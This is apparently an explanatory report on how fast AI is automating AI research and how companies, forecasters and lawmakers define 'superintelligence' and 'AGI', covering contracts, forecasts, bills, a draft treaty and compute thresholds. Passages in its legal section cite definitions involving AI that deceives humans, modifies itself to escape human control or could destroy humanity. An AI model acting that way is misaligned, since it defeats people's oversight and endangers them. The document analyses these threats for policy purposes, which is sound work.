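Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a bottleneck of this sort. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the slow step. Anthropic still expects research to keep accelerating even if people continue to choose its direction, because choosing direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and AI did everything else a hundred times faster, research would be about 17 times as fast. This assumes people could choose directions for 17 times as many projects without choosing worse ones. It also assumes the mix of work stays the same, although fewer experiments might be needed if they were better chosen, and more code might need more review.

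### How much of AI research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work and does none of it with full autonomy.

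IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic made the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The sample is large, but a model's ratings of the importance of its own work are weak evidence.

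The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A larger gain would have to come partly from tasks that people and Claude do together.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finish a task unaided. Their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But their abilities are uneven even within AI research. In one breakdown, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

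Agents do best when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Evidence about judgement is less favourable. Anthropic selected moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path, then asked Claude for a better next step. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

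*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents a harder test, the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released better models since July. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that people keep a large advantage in choosing goals.

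### How much faster AI is improving

Anthropic let METR examine internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interview its researchers. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

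Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In September, Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration, and its estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5 times. By early November, it was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She may be right, but METR's range also includes a much smaller acceleration.

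Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, which include that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

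METR's result is compatible with the estimate of 9% per point. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve while the company keeps adding chips and staff, whereas Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep speeding up without those additions. A feedback loop too weak to sustain that acceleration can still double the pace of progress. Both the pace and the strength of the loop may become harder to estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

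### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay within AI research and a few similar subjects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. A self-sustaining acceleration needs only the narrow ones. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, especially in software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's doubling was measured on the Capabilities Index, whose tests come mostly from such subjects, so it can't show whether progress in other subjects has sped up too.

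They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until little further improvement is possible. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. After that, progress depends on the parts that AI doesn't yet improve.

Whether gains spread to other domains depends largely on what kind of discovery drives them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better text filtering and better training exercises. If that is right, a hundred thousand AI researchers would still have to collect separate data for accounting, surgery and diplomacy. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a system built only to score well on benchmarks might find a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. Such a discovery about learning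 itself would help in almost every domain at once and address the weakness in learning that LeCun illustrated with the teenage driver.

### Experiments, scarce data and judgement

Anthropic expects AI that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. It also accepts that no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If a new drug takes one year to design and nine years to test, an AI that designed it in a day would still need nine years to find out whether it worked.

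But human scientists would also need nine years. The AI could be far better than any of them at designing drugs and trials, and so superhuman in that domain, long before it cured anyone. Slow experiments delay the benefits of superhuman skill more than they delay the skill itself.

Slow experiments do delay a skill when an AI can learn it only from experiments. The DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* considers it very unlikely that a modern model would reason its way to general relativity if its training text contained only the science from before Newton. If today's models likewise need new concepts to go much further in biology or physics, they may have to get them from physical experiments, because nobody can accurately simulate a whole organism. Progress would then depend on the speed of laboratories as well as chips, and some laboratory steps, such as chemical reactions, take a fixed amount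 of time.

Scarce data matters less where a good simulator exists. AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules of chess are a perfect simulator of chess. AI could help build simulators for other work, but a system will learn the right lessons from a simulated patient or negotiation only if it behaves like a real one, and someone has to check that against real cases.

Judgement might improve in the same way as other skills. Anthropic points out that AI systems once couldn't explain why a joke was funny and later learned to, and suggests that research taste might follow. This is a fair reason not to assume that any ability will always be unique to humans. But people have written a great deal about jokes, while researchers rarely record why they abandoned a project, so models may have much less material from which to learn research taste.

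Large groups of AI agents could make up for some of these weaknesses, even if no single system surpassed humans in a domain. But adding agents helps little when each step depends on the one before it.

### Evidence for one transition or several

METR's comparison of time horizons suggests a way to test whether automated research would bring other domains along. In the earlier example, one horizon was 50 times the other and both doubled every four months. If the longer horizon is for programming and the shorter one is for office work on a computer, automated research could change how fast both horizons grow, or only the one for programming.

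| What happens | Ratio of the two horizons after a year | Time office work then needs to reach programming's level at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep doubling every 4 months | 50 | 23 months |
| Both speed up to every 2 months | 50 | 11 months |
| Only programming speeds up to every 2 months | 400 | 35 months |

In the second row, AI is as uneven as before but the lag has halved. If both horizons doubled every two weeks, the lag would be about 11 weeks, and for most purposes people would experience a single transition. In the third row, they would experience separate transitions in programming and office work, years apart.

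A single transition would therefore become more likely if domains with slow feedback began to speed up along with AI research. A speedup would be most convincing in a field for which developers had bought little training data, since that would suggest AI had found a better way to learn. It would also help to know whether progress kept accelerating at a developer whose supply of chips had stopped growing. A series of transitions would become more likely if mathematics and programming pulled further ahead while fields such as laboratory work and management continued at their old pace, or if each burst of progress ended when it reached a step that AI couldn't do.

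The DeepMind researchers think that if AI keeps accelerating, it may bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology rather than a single leap when AGI arrives. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR have so far measured AI research and general benchmarks. Their results show that the work of building AI is speeding up, but they can't distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

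## How companies and forecasters use the term

Companies and forecasters have to make plans before anyone knows whether automating AI research will lead to similar progress in other fields. They use "superintelligence" and "AGI" to set goals, raise money, write contracts and predict dates, and some of these uses need much more precision than others. A company can work towards a roughly described goal, but a contract whose terms change when AI reaches a certain level needs a more precise definition, because both sides have to agree on whether AI has reached it.

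### What three companies promise

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The founders describe the company as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Their founding statement neither defines superintelligence nor gives a test for recognising it. They promise to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but do not explain how they would compare the two. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever meant safety as in nuclear safety, not what internet companies call "trust and safety".

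The goal was still useful to investors and recruits because it showed that the founders would not spend their time on a series of ordinary products. The founders also said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Choosing that direction doesn't require an exact threshold. The lack of a definition would matter more when the company had to decide whether its one product was finished. The founders probably use "superintelligence" in something close to Bostrom's sense, since they call building it the most important technical problem of our time.

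In a public letter in July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them achieve their goals, create things and be better friends, Hayden Field reported for The Verge. Banker's *Meta инвестира милиарди в самоуки AI модели и ново поколение умни очила* (2025) adds that he contrasted this with rivals who, he claimed, want to control superintelligence centrally and use it to automate all valuable work. 444's *Zuckerberg* (2025) notes that he didn't explain exactly how superintelligence would differ from ordinary AI. But Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025), a report on Meta's earnings call the same day, gives the definition as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", and says it was probably still years away.

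An AI that surpassed people in every way would have no weak domains. This is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all", although Bostrom also requires a wide margin. A personal assistant could help someone be a better friend without surpassing anyone at physics, so Meta could deliver what the letter describes by giving a good assistant to a very large number of people, long before it had an AI that met the definition from the call.

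Meta's later statements are mostly about delivering superintelligence to users. In *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*, South (2026) reports that Zuckerberg opened an earnings call in spring 2026 by saying Meta was on track to bring personal superintelligence to billions of people. In its October results, Meta (2026) counted the launch of its assistant Muse as a milestone towards that goal. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Muse is how Meta will bring personal superintelligence to everyone. He said this in a week when the company was selling shares under a plan to raise nearly $100 billion. Investors can check how many people use Muse, but that number doesn't measure how close Meta is to AI that surpasses people in every way.

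Microsoft uses two narrower terms. In June 2025, its AI division described a "path to medical superintelligence" and reported that its diagnostic system had solved 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty-one doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without the colleagues and reference books that most doctors would consult on a difficult case. In November, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the division, introduced "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits, serves people and often specialises in one kind of problem. He described medical superintelligence as including expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis.

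A medical superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to be far better than the best doctors, and a system with expert-level diagnosis would only match them. "Humanist" describes whom the AI serves and how much freedom it has, so the term sets no minimum level of ability. The medical goal would be the easiest of these to test, because a hospital could compare patients' results with and without the system.

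### The vocabulary of autumn 2026

By October 2026, some executives were using "superintelligence" for AI that already existed. About a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", CNBC compared the third-quarter earnings calls of large technology companies. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* summarises CNBC's finding that Zuckerberg and Musk had switched to the new term, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had kept "AI". Andy Jassy of Amazon said "AI" more than a dozen times in his opening remarks, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026).

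Zuckerberg had been talking about personal superintelligence for more than a year, so he had not really switched. EconoTimes found nothing to connect either man's wording with the order, but many people on social media assumed a connection. indy100's *Mark Zuckerberg ripped for copying word Trump promoted* collects their reactions to a post in which Zuckerberg said that superintelligence would create opportunities for businesses, then announced a service to help businesses "use AI". He seems to have used "superintelligence" and "AI" interchangeably there.

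Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI business from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. SpaceX also has a "Super Intelligence" segment, which rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* reports that this segment brought in $7.6 billion and overtook the satellite internet service Starlink as the company's largest business. Customers could use the rented capacity for ordinary tasks such as weather forecasting. The term now refers both to SpaceX's biggest source of revenue and to a machine that Sutskever's company has yet to build.

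Amanda Caswell, who wrote the Tom's Guide article, complains that the label doesn't tell customers how well a product works, where it makes mistakes or when a person should check it. She also worries that people will check a chatbot's answers less carefully if they think it is superintelligent. That is plausible, but she cites no experiment. The Free Press Journal reports a different objection from the AI professor David Krueger, who says the word already means AI so far beyond humans that controlling it would be very difficult or impossible. Anyone who wants to warn the public about that kind of AI now has to distinguish it from Grok.

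### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The term "AGI" once had legal effect in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft invested billions of dollars and received rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The arrangement was meant to keep such a powerful technology out of one investor's hands, but it also let OpenAI end much of what Microsoft had paid for by declaring that it had built AGI.

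OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, by December 2024 AGI also had a financial definition of roughly $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check whether a company had met the second definition, but it measures business success rather than what the AI can do. A company could make $100 billion from systems that were good at only a few things, or build AGI and make very little because competitors had built it too.

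In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, and OpenAI would offer other developers access to its models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first (passages collected by Willison).

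The panel reduced the conflict of interest but left the definition as vague as before, since its members would still have had to decide how much valuable work counted as "most". The fixed dates limited how much depended on their decision. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2029, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, but it would have kept the models for another three years and lost the research methods only one year early.

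The two companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, they agreed new terms. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Those payments had been due to stop once AGI arrived.

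Vagueness may not be why the companies dropped AGI as a trigger. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business, so the partners had other reasons to renegotiate. But they could have kept AGI as the end point for the payments, and they chose the end of 2030 instead. That date doesn't depend on what AI can do, but the companies won't need a panel to decide whether it has arrived.

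### How wording moves forecasts

Like the panel, forecasters need a question that someone can eventually answer. Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, and each replaces the word with a set of tests.

To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a conversational Turing test, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, and learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" must pass a much harder two-hour Turing test, score highly on academic and programming questions, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. In late July 2026, the forecasters predicted August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

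Neither date is a forecast of superintelligence. A system that surpassed every scientist and writer might be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and still not meet the second question's criteria because no robot was good enough to build the car. The first date could also be late only because AI companies have little to gain from mastering an old video game.

| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
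|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system passes the "weakly general" tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system passes the "general" tests, including the model car | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
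| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

These dates come from different people at different times, so wording can't explain all of the differences. The two from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, are the best evidence of the effect of wording because they come from the same survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results from 2,778 researchers. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able, or very nearly able, to do every occupation. Yet the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks.

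Before the second question, respondents were asked about particular occupations, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of difficult cases that people overlook when they read "every task". Whatever the reason, a journalist could use the same survey to report either that experts expect machines to outperform us within a generation or that they don't expect it until the next century.

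The Forecasting Research Institute's date is also easy to misread because it assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. Its experts gave a median date of 2050 on that assumption, and a median chance of 80% that the assumption is true. They therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or roughly 40% (roughly, because this combines the medians of two separate answers). The year by which they think AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050. The standard is also high, since an AI that outperformed nine professionals in ten in every such occupation except one would not meet it.

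### The milestones in "AI 2027"

The authors of "AI 2027" do forecast superintelligence, but they divide the path to it into stages. Their scenario of April 2025 began with a "superhuman coder", and their model of December 2025 has five main milestones:

- An automated coder can do all the programming at a leading AI project, so that the project no longer needs human programmers.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the research as well.
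- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

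The last definition turns Bostrom's "greatly" into a number. Suppose the median professional in each domain scores 70 and the best human scores 100. The gap is 30, so a superintelligence would have to score 160. The invented system with six scores passes in mathematics (180) and factual recall (190) but not in programming (150). The required score depends on the test. If another programming test put the median professional at 80, with the best human still at 100 and the system still at 150, the required score would drop to 140 and the system would pass.

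The milestones are useful even if the final one is open to dispute. Employees of an AI company will know whether it still needs people to write and check code. Anthropic still needed them in June 2026, when human review had become the slow step, so Claude was not yet an automated coder. If that milestone arrives two years late, the forecasters can move the later dates and explain why. They can also disagree about a single stage. Someone might expect an automated coder by 2029 and still doubt that automated research would produce an AI that outperformed the best doctors and managers. A forecast that gave only a date for superintelligence would not show that doubt.

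### Planning for uneven AI

Most businesses don't plan to build superintelligence, but their executives still have to decide what to do about it. The consulting firm BCG advises them to plan for AI whose abilities remain uneven. It defines AGI as expert mastery across the full breadth of human abilities, and says AGI is also called "superintelligence". If AI stays uneven, a company can gain a lot by learning to combine AI with its staff. If AI surpasses people at everything, BCG thinks no strategy would help, so executives lose nothing by ignoring that possibility. It compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that when certainty is impossible, one should choose the action with the best expected result.

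BCG supports its advice with a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Because the question was about current approaches, a researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2035 could have given that answer.

The wager works only if AI either stays uneven in the way it is now or surpasses people at everything, and BCG's own example suggests a third possibility. AI already writes much of the code at software companies, but the companies still need engineers to design whole systems and take responsibility for the result. AI could learn to do that work within a few years and still be bad at managing a sales team. Whether or not AGI ever arrives, a software company could prepare for this by hiring fewer junior programmers, signing shorter office leases or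 training its engineers for other jobs.

The word "superintelligence" can give a research laboratory some guidance on whether to build one very general system or twenty specialised products. A software company that needs to know when AI will be able to design its systems could give the latest model a real design job every few months and have its engineers judge the result.

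## How laws, treaties and governments define the term

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to describe it in advance, in words that developers can obey and courts can apply. In autumn 2025, a public statement, a US Senate bill and a draft treaty each offered a description, and a second bill followed in September 2026. Six days after that bill appeared, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

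### What a legal definition has to do

A ban on developing superintelligence has to apply before anyone has built it. Most definitions in ordinary use are hard to apply that early, because they describe how well a finished system performs. By the time a test could show that a developer had broken the law, the system that the ban was meant to prevent would already exist.

Other people also have to be able to check whether the definition applies. In the United States, a criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids, and courts can strike it down if it is too vague. A treaty needs a checkable definition because rival governments won't trust each other to say whether it applies.

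The definition should also cover the systems that lawmakers fear and few others, so that the law doesn't ban useful software and developers can't get around it. A law that covered only AI able to surpass people at every cognitive task would be too narrow, because a developer could avoid it by deliberately training a model to play chess badly.

It is hard to meet all of these requirements at once, and nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't measure how close a country is to having a bomb, so it measures nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh. As a simplification, it treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

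### Definitions that compare AI with people

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

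This definition is close to Bostrom's, and no model of late 2026 satisfies it. Unlike most definitions, it also specifies which humans to compare the AI with. But a law that used this wording would apply too late, because a developer would be in breach only once the system was finished.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a month earlier. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and it might be able to change its own functions in ways that escape human control. The bill's performance threshold is much lower than one that requires a system to "significantly outperform" humans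 on "essentially all" tasks.

The loose wording does little harm in this bill because the bill neither bans superintelligence nor bases companies' duties on the term. It would have the Department of Energy test powerful AI systems and give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the testing would cover any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (single calculations), and developers who didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

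The definition matters much more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Anyone who violated its prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". But the sponsors have described the banned technology in several ways.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can, or could easily be modified to, "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The same day, Sanders described it on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". That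 is a much higher standard than matching people in a broad range of domains, which is roughly what many researchers mean by AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that day that the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does, it could also meet the summary's definition of superintelligence.

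The description had become narrower by the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". AI that only matches people no longer qualifies, and "most domains" has replaced "a broad range".

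The release still doesn't specify which humans count or how to divide the domains. The invented system that was brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at office work beats the median adult in five of its six domains and the best specialist in four. Both are majorities, so it would be illegal either way. If the developer's lawyer persuaded the court that office work was five domains, the system would still beat the median adult in nine domains out of ten, but the best specialist in only four. The verdict, which could send someone to prison, would then depend on which humans the court used for comparison.

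### Definitions based on danger

Under the sponsors' second test, a system also counts as superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. This test doesn't compare AI with people, so the result doesn't depend on how many domains the system has mastered or how anyone weights them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, uses the same idea in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

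A definition like this describes exactly what its drafters fear, but nobody can safely test whether a model meets it. A developer would deny that its model could destroy humanity, an opponent would disagree, and a court would have no experiment to rely on. Whether the model met the definition would also depend partly on how well prepared the world was, as with the proposed term "overwhelming superintelligence".

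MIRI's draft avoids this problem. If a developer exceeds the technical limits without authorisation from the treaty's international agency, governments must assume that the developer is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors therefore have to apply only the limits, not the definition. The definition provides the reason for the limits and guides the agency when it revises them.

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban systems with early signs of danger, as well as superintelligence itself. The bill calls these signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They include systems' capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar considers it critical that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams'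 *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Experts can test for some of these abilities, much as developers do for their own capability thresholds. But the list needs a minimum level for each ability. Poker programs have deceived professional players by bluffing for years, and no legislator is trying to ban them. At the other extreme, Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. A ban on all models that help with such weapons might apply to a product that many businesses use.

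### Objections to a ban and the sponsors' replies

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that no technical, scientific or legal definition can tell us when a model has become superintelligent. He also thinks a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all. A ban could have this effect even without a clear threshold, because developers who didn't know what counted as superintelligence would probably avoid improvements that fell well short of it, especially if they could go to prison for breaking the ban.

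Raus would rather enforce existing laws against hacking, fraud and theft, and amend them where they fall short. That makes sense for most harms, but it doesn't answer people who fear extinction, since they want to prevent a single event after which prosecution would be impossible.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to ban. Their press release does give this impression, because it describes current models that can break into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI.

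To some extent, though, the sponsors intend this. In the release, Casar says that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing humans in AI research, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise their removal. So a company might be able to keep a model if it could remove the dangerous ability. Someone who opposes this disagrees with the policy, and a better definition of superintelligence wouldn't change their mind. The problem lies in the definition only if the bill also bans models that nobody considers dangerous.

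The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, also objects for a reason that doesn't depend on the definition. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Unlike the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, which could end if its two conditions were met, the Sanders-Casar ban has no conditions for ending, although a later Congress could repeal it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worries, also withheld its endorsement and asked for "a more measured approach".

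Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. When people proposed relying on companies' voluntary commitments, he replied that this "is not how this works in any other industry". The new department would write the detailed rules with advice from a board of scientists. Companies would submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before releasing them.

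This is the sponsors' best answer to the charge of vagueness, because US law often sets a broad standard and lets a regulator turn it into tests. New medicines must be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides what evidence is enough. A company that isn't sure can ask the regulator before selling the drug. Under a similar system, an AI developer would rarely have to guess what "most domains" meant. The answer is less convincing for the ban itself, because the ban carries long prison sentences and would cover everyone, including people who had never sought approval.

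The Statement on Superintelligence drew the same complaint. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that it was too vague to turn into policy. Supporters answered that it was not meant as a draft law. It showed that people who agree on little else oppose building superintelligence for now, and a short text can show that without being precise enough for a judge to apply.

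People in the industry who supported the Sanders-Casar bill also mostly cited the risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a researcher on OpenAI's safety team endorsed it because superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". People who build these models evidently understand the term well enough to fear what it describes, but it could still be too vague to enforce in law.

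### Computing power as a substitute

Lawmakers who want a number usually choose the amount of computing power that a developer uses to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

- $C$ is the number of operations in the training run.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, that it uses for each token.
- $D$ is the number of tokens of training text.

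The factor of 6 counts the operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these numbers by 6 gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't define superintelligence. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. They can argue their model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them.

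A computing threshold meets the first two requirements for a legal definition. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training, because they have to reserve it. Inspectors can check their figures by counting chips and measuring electricity use. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about a month to reach $10^{25}$ operations. A cluster that size is hard to hide from a government that tracks chip sales.

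MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require monitoring of those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. It would also place under supervision any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, so someone who stayed below the chip limit would struggle to break the training limit in secret. But 16 H100s would cost only about half a million dollars, so many university laboratories would have to register their chips.

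Computing power tracks capability poorly. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, around six times as many as DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the usual tests. The EU's presumption therefore applies to GPT-4 but not to the stronger model. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found it more efficient to use computing power on later stages of training.

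A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a capability level that took $10^{25}$ operations in 2024 would take about $10^{24}$ in 2026 and $10^{23}$ in 2028. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would apply to more and more small developers and harmless models. MIRI's draft would instead restrict research into more efficient training methods, which would make the threshold last longer but require governments to police what computer scientists study and publish.

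Training compute does not reflect some sources of danger. It is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or a hundred thousand, and whether the model spends a second or a week on a problem. Specialised biological models need little computing power to train, so President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for most models but only $10^{23}$ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

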